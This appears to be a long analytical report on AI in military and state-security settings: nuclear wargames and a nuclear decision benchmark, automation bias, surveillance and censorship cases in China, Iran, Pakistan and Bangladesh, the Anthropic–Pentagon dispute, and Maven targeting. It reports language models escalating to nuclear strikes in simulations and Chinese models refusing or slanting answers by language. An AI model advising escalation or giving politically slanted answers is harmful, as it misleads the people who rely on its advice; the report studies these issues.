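Armies might use models to predict what an enemy will do, so the accuracy of the models' forecasts matters too. Between 51% and 66% of each model's predictions fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move, but 6% to 11% underestimated it by at least 200 points, some at critical moments. In one deadline game, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would use only conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes.

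### What the 95% counts

News reports described Payne's main result differently. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers only to signalling, which includes threats, but the article quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

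In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In a separate count, at least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 games. In the one game where neither did, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125.

Axios reported the paper's claim correctly, but the claim is somewhat too strong. Payne counts every option from 450 upwards as tactical use, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. He mentions three cases in which a side threatened the enemy's cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three different games, and no one used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, only 17 games, or 81%, included a nuclear attack. The right figure is therefore between 81% and 95%.

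The count also includes accidents, which could turn a threat a model chose at 350 into a strike at 450. Payne doesn't report how many games crossed the line only by accident, but he does report how each of the three full nuclear wars began. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725 before accidents pushed it to 1000. Gemini chose the third deliberately, in a scenario where the players were told "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate."

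Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave lower figures, about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. Neither matches Payne's count of games, but they may be averages across the three models. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of 76%. The average for threats against cities or worse is 43%.

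### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Models looked far more cautious in a much larger study from August 2026. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

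On escalation, a model could recommend none, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the options each time because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Almost all of these recommended only a threat. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude never recommended nuclear use.

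The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once probably won't see that advice, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Part of this variation comes from the researchers' settings, which allowed the models some randomness. An army could reduce the randomness and get more consistent answers, but not necessarily better ones.

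The choice of country mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points, when the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

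Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their results don't show whether 8% or 23% is more or less than experts would choose.

### Why the two results differ so much

Differences between models can't fully explain the studies' different results, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. The model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers but reached 450 or higher in every one of Payne's deadline games.

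| | Payne's tournament | Jensen and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What the headline figure counts | Whole games, with about 31 choices in each | Single answers |
| What the model responds to | An opponent's moves over many turns | One short scenario |
| What earns points | Escalating further than the opponent | Nothing |
| Accidents | Always make the action more extreme | None |
| Nuclear attacks | In 81% to 95% of games | In less than 2% of answers |

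Much of the gap arises because each game gives the players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a game had 31 choices, and each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one strike. At a 5% chance, 80% would. So models that rarely choose a nuclear strike can still produce a tournament in which most games include one.

Per choice, Payne's models were only moderately more extreme than those in the benchmark. He lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, which is 4% of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament. Choices at that level on the last turn would add to this share. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, uses one of his charts to show that no model's actions reached that level more than 11% of the time. The overall share is therefore between 4%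 and 11%, counting threats at 850 and 950 as well as attacks.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules. In Payne's game, a model that escalated more than its opponent gained territory, and a model that conceded lost it. Threats against cities didn't count fully until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models another reason to use one. As the LessWrong post points out, accidents could only increase escalation. The benchmark has none of these rules. Payne's scenarios also encouraged escalation, and one told the players that success required "decisive nuclear action". Wording alone seems unlikely to explain much, since even mentioning national survival and a nuclear strike changed the benchmark's figures by at most 8 points. But nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

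The benchmark is a better guide to what happens when a staff officer asks a model one question. The tournament is closer to a crisis in which staff consult a model every few hours for two weeks. No human made decisions in either experiment, whereas real staff could ignore the model's advice.

### Does a model's behaviour say anything about a human crisis?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think that people have drawn the wrong lesson from such games. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie runs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement. Players bring their experience, professional habits and fears, and the organisers learn from the reasons players give afterwards. If language models replace the players, the game produces data about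 language models. Panda and Reddie also reject the hope that such games could replace wargames with people.

Panda and Reddie suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Much less of it is about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. They admit that this explanation is only a plausible guess.

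They are less accurate about Payne's own explanation. They say he thinks that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, makes models escalate. Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained until it faced a deadline that meant certain defeat.

Their main objection is right, and some researchers who run these games accept it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of conflict, acknowledges that models cannot replace experiments on human participants. Payne calls the method useful only if researchers check it against human reasoning, and Lamparth and colleagues found large differences when they compared models with people. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons.

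However, the objection doesn't apply to what the models would advise. If an officer asks a model what to do next, the data that matters is data about the model. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to the missile silos, but that armed forces already use these models to advise strategists. According to Axios, the American military used Claude in its raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

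The experiments give two reasons to be careful with such advice. First, it can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis, such as someone asking the question again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that it also changes with language. According to Jensen and colleagues' report of that study, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Second, a model can look safe in one test and not in another. An army that had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have concluded that it was too timid.

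All the models in these studies are older than today's strongest. Payne tested GPT-5.2, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may be more careful or more aggressive, and nobody can tell which from the old results, because Jensen and colleagues found no simple pattern even among models of about the same age. A plateau would help a little, because if companies stopped releasing better models every few months, an army could test the version it actually uses and expect the results to stay valid.

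### Do people follow the machine?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on when people follow bad advice. The 9,000 participants were adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

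People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the AI also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in themselves and how the researchers described the system.

If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short training course might do harm by moving officers from distrust to overconfidence. The effect of the description also matters for false nuclear alarms, because people would naturally describe a warning system with an excellent record as highly reliable.

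The experiment is limited as evidence about a nuclear crisis because the participants were ordinary adults and no lives depended on their answers. Changing one's answer to match the software can also be reasonable. Someone who is right 70% of the time makes fewer errors by always following software that is right 90% of the time. That rule is good for sorting thousands of aircraft but bad for a nuclear alarm, where a single wrong decision could outweigh every right one.

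The experiment also suggests why promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may not be enough. Real errors officers have made with targeting software are better evidence of this than surveys.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a leader can make such a threat more convincing by giving up some control over what happens next. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested an extreme version of this in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). British members of parliament and two samples of the British public read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. The researchers varied whether the nuclear threat was vague, depended on a human decision, or would be carried out by an automatic launch system.

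The automatic threat could be more credible than the others and could make people more willing to back down. Automation can therefore tempt a government that wants to frighten its enemies, even one that has promised to keep humans in control. An ordinary program that launches when enemy troops cross a line would be enough, so a plateau in AI progress would not remove the temptation.

An automatic threat is convincing because no leader can call off the launch, which also makes it dangerous. Suppose a human-controlled threat makes the enemy back down 30% of the time, and the leader launches in 5% of the remaining cases. The chance of a nuclear launch is 3.5%. If an automatic system makes the enemy back down 45% of the time and always launches otherwise, the chance is 55%. To be as safe as the human-controlled threat, the automatic system would have to make the enemy back down in at least 96.5%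 of crises.

These figures are invented, and the real effect might be smaller or larger. Survey respondents know the crisis is not real and accept what the researchers tell them about the launch system. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine exists and that nobody can turn it off. An enemy that believed this might back down, but might also try to destroy or hack the system first.

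Payne's models were much less likely to back down, doing so after only a quarter of their opponents' nuclear moves. But none of the models could hand the decision to a machine, so his results don't contradict those of Schwartz and Horowitz.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Drones might make a crisis less dangerous, because a government has less reason to take revenge when nobody has died. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He ran the same crisis several times with national security professionals, varying whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone escalated less. He then checked the result with a survey experiment. This is the kind of wargame Panda and Reddie have in mind, with human players who can explain their choices, but it had too few groups of players to estimate the effect precisely.

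The American responses to two incidents in 2019 fit Lin-Greenberg's theory. In June, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, a rocket attack that Washington blamed on an Iranian-backed militia killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia and days later killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, though the contractor's death was not the only reason for killing him.

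Earlier research on drones points the other way. Leaders who don't have to risk a pilot are more willing to send an aircraft somewhere dangerous, so there may be more incidents. Suppose a country flies crewed aircraft near a rival and loses four in separate incidents over a decade, each with a 5% chance of starting a war. The chance of war over the decade is about 19%. If it switches to drones and loses twelve, each with only a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance over the decade rises to about 22%. With six drone losses, it would be about 11%, so whether drones make war more likely depends on how many more risks leaders take with them. Lin-Greenberg's games don't measure that, because in them the aircraft is already in the air.

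The drones in Lin-Greenberg's experiment also had human pilots on the ground and did not kill anyone. A government whose sailors are killed by an autonomous drone has suffered the same loss as if a pilot had fired, and it may not believe the other side's claim that the software made a mistake. In Payne's games, the models never admitted to an accident, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Nobody has yet run Lin-Greenberg's experiment with a drone that chose the target itself.

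## Case reports: surveillance and censorship in use

Researchers piece together evidence of how governments use surveillance and censorship software, one country at a time, from tenders, leaked files, job advertisements, official boasts and witness accounts.

### China: police, courts and prisons

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese police, courts and internet companies added language models to older systems between 2023 and 2025. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute published the report, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for it.

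The older systems recognise faces and track phones. In late 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Some protesters covered their faces and never spoke to an officer, but police still came to their homes and warned them not to protest again. The police had phone trackers as well as cameras, and phone trackers can identify people whose faces are covered. The cameras had not prevented the protests. Within weeks the government dropped most of its lockdown rules, though the virus was also spreading too fast for them to work.

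Many Chinese cities have built a "city brain", a control centre that pools data from many sources so that officials can act in time on information such as a face recognition match. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls and illegal rubbish dumping. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, and a Shanghai outlet reported in 2019 that it shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. In Hangzhou, according to the police ministry's newspaper, a similar system recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Police chose to publicise that case, so it doesn't show how often the system misses people or flags the wrong ones.

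Tenders are even weaker evidence. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, asked for software that would spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Baidu won the contract, but that doesn't prove that the alarm works or that anybody responds to it. In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to help predict risks and dispatch officers. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI is still at an early stage in these networks. They warn that officials and vendors both gain by exaggerating, and say they did not check such claims in detail.

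The evidence is better for Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek built to pool data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021, confirmed that it fed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, into decisions on arrest, detention and bail. Prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation. In a newer Shanghai system, a prosecutor who wants to depart from the software's advice must explain why and fill in an approval form. This makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing with it, which gives prosecutors a reason to defer beyond the habit or haste that usually causes automation bias.

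The software may not change many verdicts, because Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. It probably has more effect on who gets arrested and how fast a case moves. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early versions of a police platform wrongly marked some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow the platform without question.

| Use | Better-documented practice | Claims and plans |
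|---|---|---|
| Finding protesters | Police visited masked protesters at home in 2022 | An alarm whenever a crowd gathers |
| Choosing whom to arrest | The 206 System in Shanghai and the police platform in Xinjiang | Language models that predict risks for the police |
| Preparing cases | Software that recommends sentences to Shanghai prosecutors | Officials in Anhui province say software cuts the time to review a case by 50% to 70% |
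| Running prisons | Cameras and sensors that track prisoners | Software that reads anger in a prisoner's face |

Apart from the newer tools for prosecutors, most of the practices in the middle column predate ChatGPT, so a plateau in AI progress would leave them in place.

### How Chinese models describe sensitive pictures

Ryan and colleagues also ran their own test, which doesn't depend on officials' statements. They showed 200 images to four Chinese and two American models and asked each model to describe the image and explain its likely context. Of the images, 160 covered 12 subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and Tibetan independence. The other 40 were controls, including photographs of Black Lives Matter protests in the United States. The researchers asked in English, in the simplified Chinese used on the mainland, and in the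 traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and they ran every test three times.

The results depended heavily on which company hosted the model. Through Alibaba's international service, Alibaba's model Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images, and the rest produced error messages about inappropriate content. Through an American host, the same model answered 98% of prompts in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Zhipu AI's model GLM answered nearly everything on an American host, but on Zhipu's own service it didn't respond to any images of Communist Party leaders or Uyghur protests.

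The censorship happens in at least two places. Developers' servers filter prompts and responses, and an American host can leave that filter out. But Qwen still refused many prompts in Chinese on the American host, usually in its own words rather than with an error message, which suggests that some of the censorship comes from training. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the censorship that comes from training.

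The filter also blocks harmless material. On Alibaba's service, Qwen answered only 85% of the prompts about protests unrelated to China. A Chinese national standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and fewer than 5% of those they should answer. A 15% refusal rate would exceed the 5% limit if the standard covered photographs. A filter that misses very little tends to block a lot by mistake, and police classifiers have the same problem.

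Baidu's model Ernie answered almost every prompt, but its answers depended on the language. Shown a Falun Gong protest in London, it mentioned in English that the Chinese government persecutes the religious movement. In simplified Chinese, it called the group a serious danger to the public and told the user to resist cults. Such answers may censor more effectively than a refusal, because a reader who gets an error message knows that something is missing.

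A refusal or a vague answer is weak evidence of political censorship by itself. For example, ChatGPT did not name the former Chinese president Hu Jintao from his photograph, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. When a model describes the same picture differently in different languages, privacy rules can't explain the difference. It could come from deliberate tuning or from training on censored text, but the user gets a slanted answer either way.

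All the tests ran from outside China, because access to servers inside the country requires a Chinese phone number or a company account. Chatbots in China may well be stricter. The tests also can't measure how many people believe the chatbots' answers.

### How much work people still do

Ryan and colleagues say that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, though nobody outside the companies can measure the share. Software deletes obvious violations within seconds and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such software to smaller companies, which also have to censor their users.

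The researchers read more than 100 advertisements for reviewers' jobs posted in 2025. Employers wanted people with political judgement who could recognise satire, coded language and stories about to become sensitive. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about $420 to $840. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them.

Some employers wanted people who read Uyghur or Tibetan. Commercial models handle these languages badly because too few people speak them to make better models profitable, so the government is paying for the work. A state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of building a platform that monitors public opinion and gives early warning. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for human reviewers. A plateau in AI progress would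 slow that change, though companies could still improve their filters with the corrections they already collect.

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his 2024 book *The Sentinel State* that Chinese surveillance is above all labour-intensive. According to a 2024 piece in The Diplomat, also titled *The Sentinel State*, the police ministry's domestic security branch probably has about 100,000 agents. That is hardly more than the Stasi had, though China has about 85 times as many people as East Germany did.

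The Chinese Communist Party needs few surveillance staff of its own because it spreads the work among universities, neighbourhood committees, state companies and informants. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei estimated from local yearbooks that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as ordinary informants, mostly unpaid. Two police and party watch lists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. Around politically sensitive dates, local officials sometimes assign five people to watch one target. Watching everyone on the lists this way would take between 37 and 64 million people, while China has about 2 million uniformed police. Officials can therefore closely watch only a small part of the lists, and software helps mainly by showing them where to send people.

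Pei may underestimate the role of surveillance technology, because yearbooks record how many people a county watches but the government keeps the technical details of its systems secret. He says outsiders know what hardware the police have bought but very little about how it works. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, which fits a slow shift from labour to software, starting from a very large workforce.

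Pei thinks the surveillance system copes because it has few targets, and that it could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1% of the population to protest. A slump would also make the equipment harder to maintain, because local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security and cameras need regular cleaning to keep recognising faces. The cameras would need this upkeep even if AI stopped improving. But Pei doesn't expect weaker surveillance alone to bring down the regime, because the party could turn to harsher methods and only insiders plausibly threaten Xi Jinping.

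### Iran: why cut the network?

A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran's government used drones, facial recognition and a phone app to catch women who did not cover their hair. These tools did not prevent the protests that began on 28 December 2025 and, according to Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026), reached all 31 provinces.

Iranian authorities cut the internet at ten in the evening on 8 January. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* cites a monitoring group's finding that about 99% of the country's connections went offline. Security forces killed thousands of people that day and the next.

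A government with facial recognition might still shut down the network, because officers have to follow up each match. They can stop fifty organisers that way but not crowds in every province, whereas a shutdown affects everyone at once.

Iran's internet shutdown also hides what the security forces do. Human Rights Watch's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Concealing Atrocities* (2026) reported that it severely hampered attempts to confirm killings. Amnesty International's *Iran authorities unleash heavily militarized clampdown to hide protest massacres* (2026) describes a briefing in which Iranian diplomats called the shutdown a "public safety" measure against a threat organised from abroad. Radio Zamaneh quotes the president's executive deputy calling shutdowns "unavoidable" if the Islamic Republic comes under attack. Concealment and the officials' stated reasons could all have played a part.

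A shutdown also hurts the government, because businesses lose money and the security services lose the posts and messages that their software analyses. Iran tried to limit the damage by promising connections to traders and merchants, though according to Radio Zamaneh these amounted to a few access points. The decision to shut down the internet suggests that by 8 January the authorities cared more about stopping people from communicating than about monitoring them.

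The shutdown did not end the protests by itself, as large demonstrations appear to have stopped after the killings of 8 and 9 January, mass arrests and a night-time curfew. The British government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) cites a human rights news agency that had counted 6,221 confirmed deaths and 42,324 arrests by 28 January, with another 17,091 deaths under investigation. Other estimates of the death toll ranged from 5,000 to 20,000, and the lack of internet access made them hard to check. Middle East Eye reports that both the government and opposition media abroad spread pictures and videos made with AI, so even the images that got out were hard to trust.

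The killings and the shutdown started on the same day, so we can't separate their effects using this case alone. Earlier protests help a little. In November 2019 Iran cut the internet for about a week and killed hundreds of people, and the protests ended within days. In 2022 it blocked some apps, cut mobile networks at certain hours, and killed about 550 people over several months of protests. The protests ended quickly when the government used both a full shutdown and mass shooting within a few days. The shooting is more likely to be the main cause, because people who know that soldiers are firing on crowds have a reason to stay home even if their phones work. But the shutdown may have made it easier for the government to order the shooting.

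Surveillance probably mattered more afterwards. The authorities summoned 11,026 people to security offices, and state media broadcast 261 forced confessions. Radio Zamaneh reports that people received threatening text messages, and EA WorldView (2026) reports a search for satellite internet terminals. We don't know how the police identified most of those they arrested. They could have used cameras, informants or the interrogation of friends. The regime survived in January because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot, and cameras help least with securing that kind of loyalty.

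### Pakistan: a firewall from abroad

Pakistan got its internet filtering systems from foreign companies. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) describes a national firewall first installed in 2018 with technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. In 2023 Pakistan replaced it with what Amnesty calls a commercial version of China's Great Firewall, supplied by the Chinese company Geedge Networks. The new system inspects internet traffic as it passes through and can block websites and the VPNs people use to get around censorship, with a capacity of about 2 million blocked connections at once. A separate system, which uses German technology, lets security agencies tap at least 4 million phones at a time.

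The evidence is stronger than a tender because it includes internal documents leaked from Geedge. The company also listed Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar among its customers. Pakistan's phone-tapping system came up in court when the wife of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, sued over the leak of her private calls. Government agencies denied having the means to tap phones, but the telecoms regulator admitted that it had ordered phone companies to install the system.

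Amnesty's figures describe capacity, so they don't show how many of the 4 million phones anyone listens to. Four million is about one in fifty of the country's mobile subscriptions. Most of what the firewall does requires little AI. It could have been built a decade ago, and a plateau in AI progress would not affect it.

On election day in February 2024, Pakistan's government shut down mobile networks, but candidates backed by Khan's party still won more seats than any other group. His rivals formed the government, and he stayed in prison. The army's influence and the courts seem to explain that outcome better than filtering, especially since the new firewall was probably not yet fully working. Pakistan so far fits Pei's expectation that countries that import Chinese equipment will watch their people more closely than before, but less closely than China does, because they lack the Communist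 Party's reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods.

### Bangladesh: when the soldiers refused

Sheikh Hasina's government, in power in Bangladesh from 2009, had a national centre for intercepting phone and internet traffic, and laws that let police arrest people for what they wrote online. In July 2024 students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. The government cut the internet on 18 July, imposed a curfew and sent in the army.

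The police also knew whom to arrest, and in late July detectives took six student leaders into custody, who then appeared in a video calling off the protests. Other organisers said the police had forced the six to make it, and the protests went on. By then people were angry mainly about the killings and didn't need instructions to come out. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August.

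On the night of 4 August, according to Reuters, the army chief and his generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day. Her government had found and silenced organisers and cut the network, but these measures failed within three weeks because it couldn't make the army fire on civilians.

Bangladesh had less advanced tools than China, and there is little sign that AI played a large part in its surveillance. A stronger system might have stopped the movement in early July, when it was still a student campaign about job quotas. However, the government would have had to recognise the danger in one of many such campaigns before the killings turned it into an uprising.

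### The United States: a company that refused

In a democracy, a software company may be able to refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did in 2026. The military had used its model Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account to the court. According to that account, the Defense Department insisted in September 2025 on using Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

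Talks collapsed in February 2026, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had traditionally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026), Dario Amodei's reasons were that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept unrestricted access. He agreed that the military must make operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

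According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are what defence contractors do. His list is longer than the two limits Anthropic says it kept, so the company and the Pentagon disagree about what it refused. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could alter Claude to stop it from doing tasks the contract allowed.

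The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The dissenting judge thought that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

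The Pentagon's ban therefore remains in force, though the Washington ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

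The refusal has been a weak check on state power so far. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Michael now says the Pentagon doesn't use it for war. The Pentagon can also turn to Anthropic's competitors, or to models that anyone can download, whose makers have no say over their use. If AI progress plateaus, rivals would have time to catch up with the best model, so one company's refusal would matter even less. The two limits were also narrow, since the one on surveillance protected only Americans.

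Anthropic claims that refusing lost it billions of dollars in business, but it could afford the loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in. The next company to refuse also faces more legal risk, because National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government may now be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

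One can reasonably argue that companies should not have this power at all, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid something the public wants. But "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and software can make it cheap to watch millions of people before legislators have decided whether to allow it. Anthropic could at least publish its objection, sue and win in one court. Chinese law requires internet companies to censor their users, and no independent court will hear a complaint about it.

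### The protests that never happened

Case reports over-represent dramatic failures of control. Reporters covered Iran and Bangladesh because millions of people could see the crowds and the bodies. If police in a Chinese town visit three people one evening and nobody marches the next day, there is usually nothing to report, so case reports may make surveillance and censorship tools look weaker than they are. Vendors and officials who publicise their successes create the opposite bias, and both biases are hard to measure.

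Comparing countries can't fill the gap. The Iranian and Bangladeshi governments both watched their opponents, cut the internet and killed protesters, but only the Bangladeshi government fell. The soldiers' choices explain the difference better than the software does, but the two countries also differ in their armies, wealth and histories. Beraja and colleagues could compare many Chinese prefectures, but there are far fewer regimes to compare, and they all differ from one another.

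## War records: AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces reveal even less about how they choose targets than police forces do about their surveillance software. Outsiders have to rely on officers' speeches, leaks, satellite pictures and death counts. Most of this material concerns the United States and Israel, which have used targeting software against opponents without nuclear weapons.

### From a sensor to a strike

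The main American system has two parts with similar names. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, produces programs that recognise objects in pictures and video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes, displays those programs' results alongside other intelligence.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a process that starts with data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports. Programs trained on earlier footage detect objects such as vehicles and people and track their movements. The Maven Smart System combines this information in one display. Planners then decide what each object is and choose which to attack and in what order, and an officer approves or rejects each strike.

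Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, explains that Maven's programs find possible targets and that planners use Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to sort the information and set priorities. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven. A planner who relies on such a model's summary may never see a report that the summary left out.

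Because a person approves the strike, Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. In November 2026, governments met at the UN to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), such a treaty would not cover Maven, because the UN definition requires one system to both select and strike a target.

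*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, reports a claim about Maven's speed by Vice Admiral Whitworth, who led the intelligence agency that runs much of the system. He said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who chose targets for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. Whitworth's claims don't cover how many of the decisions were right.

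Airwars notes that snow, dense foliage and decoys make Maven less accurate, and that accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, says the first programs sometimes scored below 10% in unfamiliar terrain. Newer versions may be much better, but an attacker looking for a nuclear power's mobile launchers would face the same conditions.

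### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Maven Smart System helped with these strikes, and that the number of targets hit reached 13,000 within a month. Brennan puts the number at more than 13,000 in 38 days.

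Staff had probably prepared much of the first day's list of a thousand targets over months, so the rate of one every 86 seconds doesn't show how long they spent on each. The average over the next 37 days, roughly 320 a day, is a better guide to how quickly they could find and approve new targets, though it also depends on the supply of aircraft and bombs.

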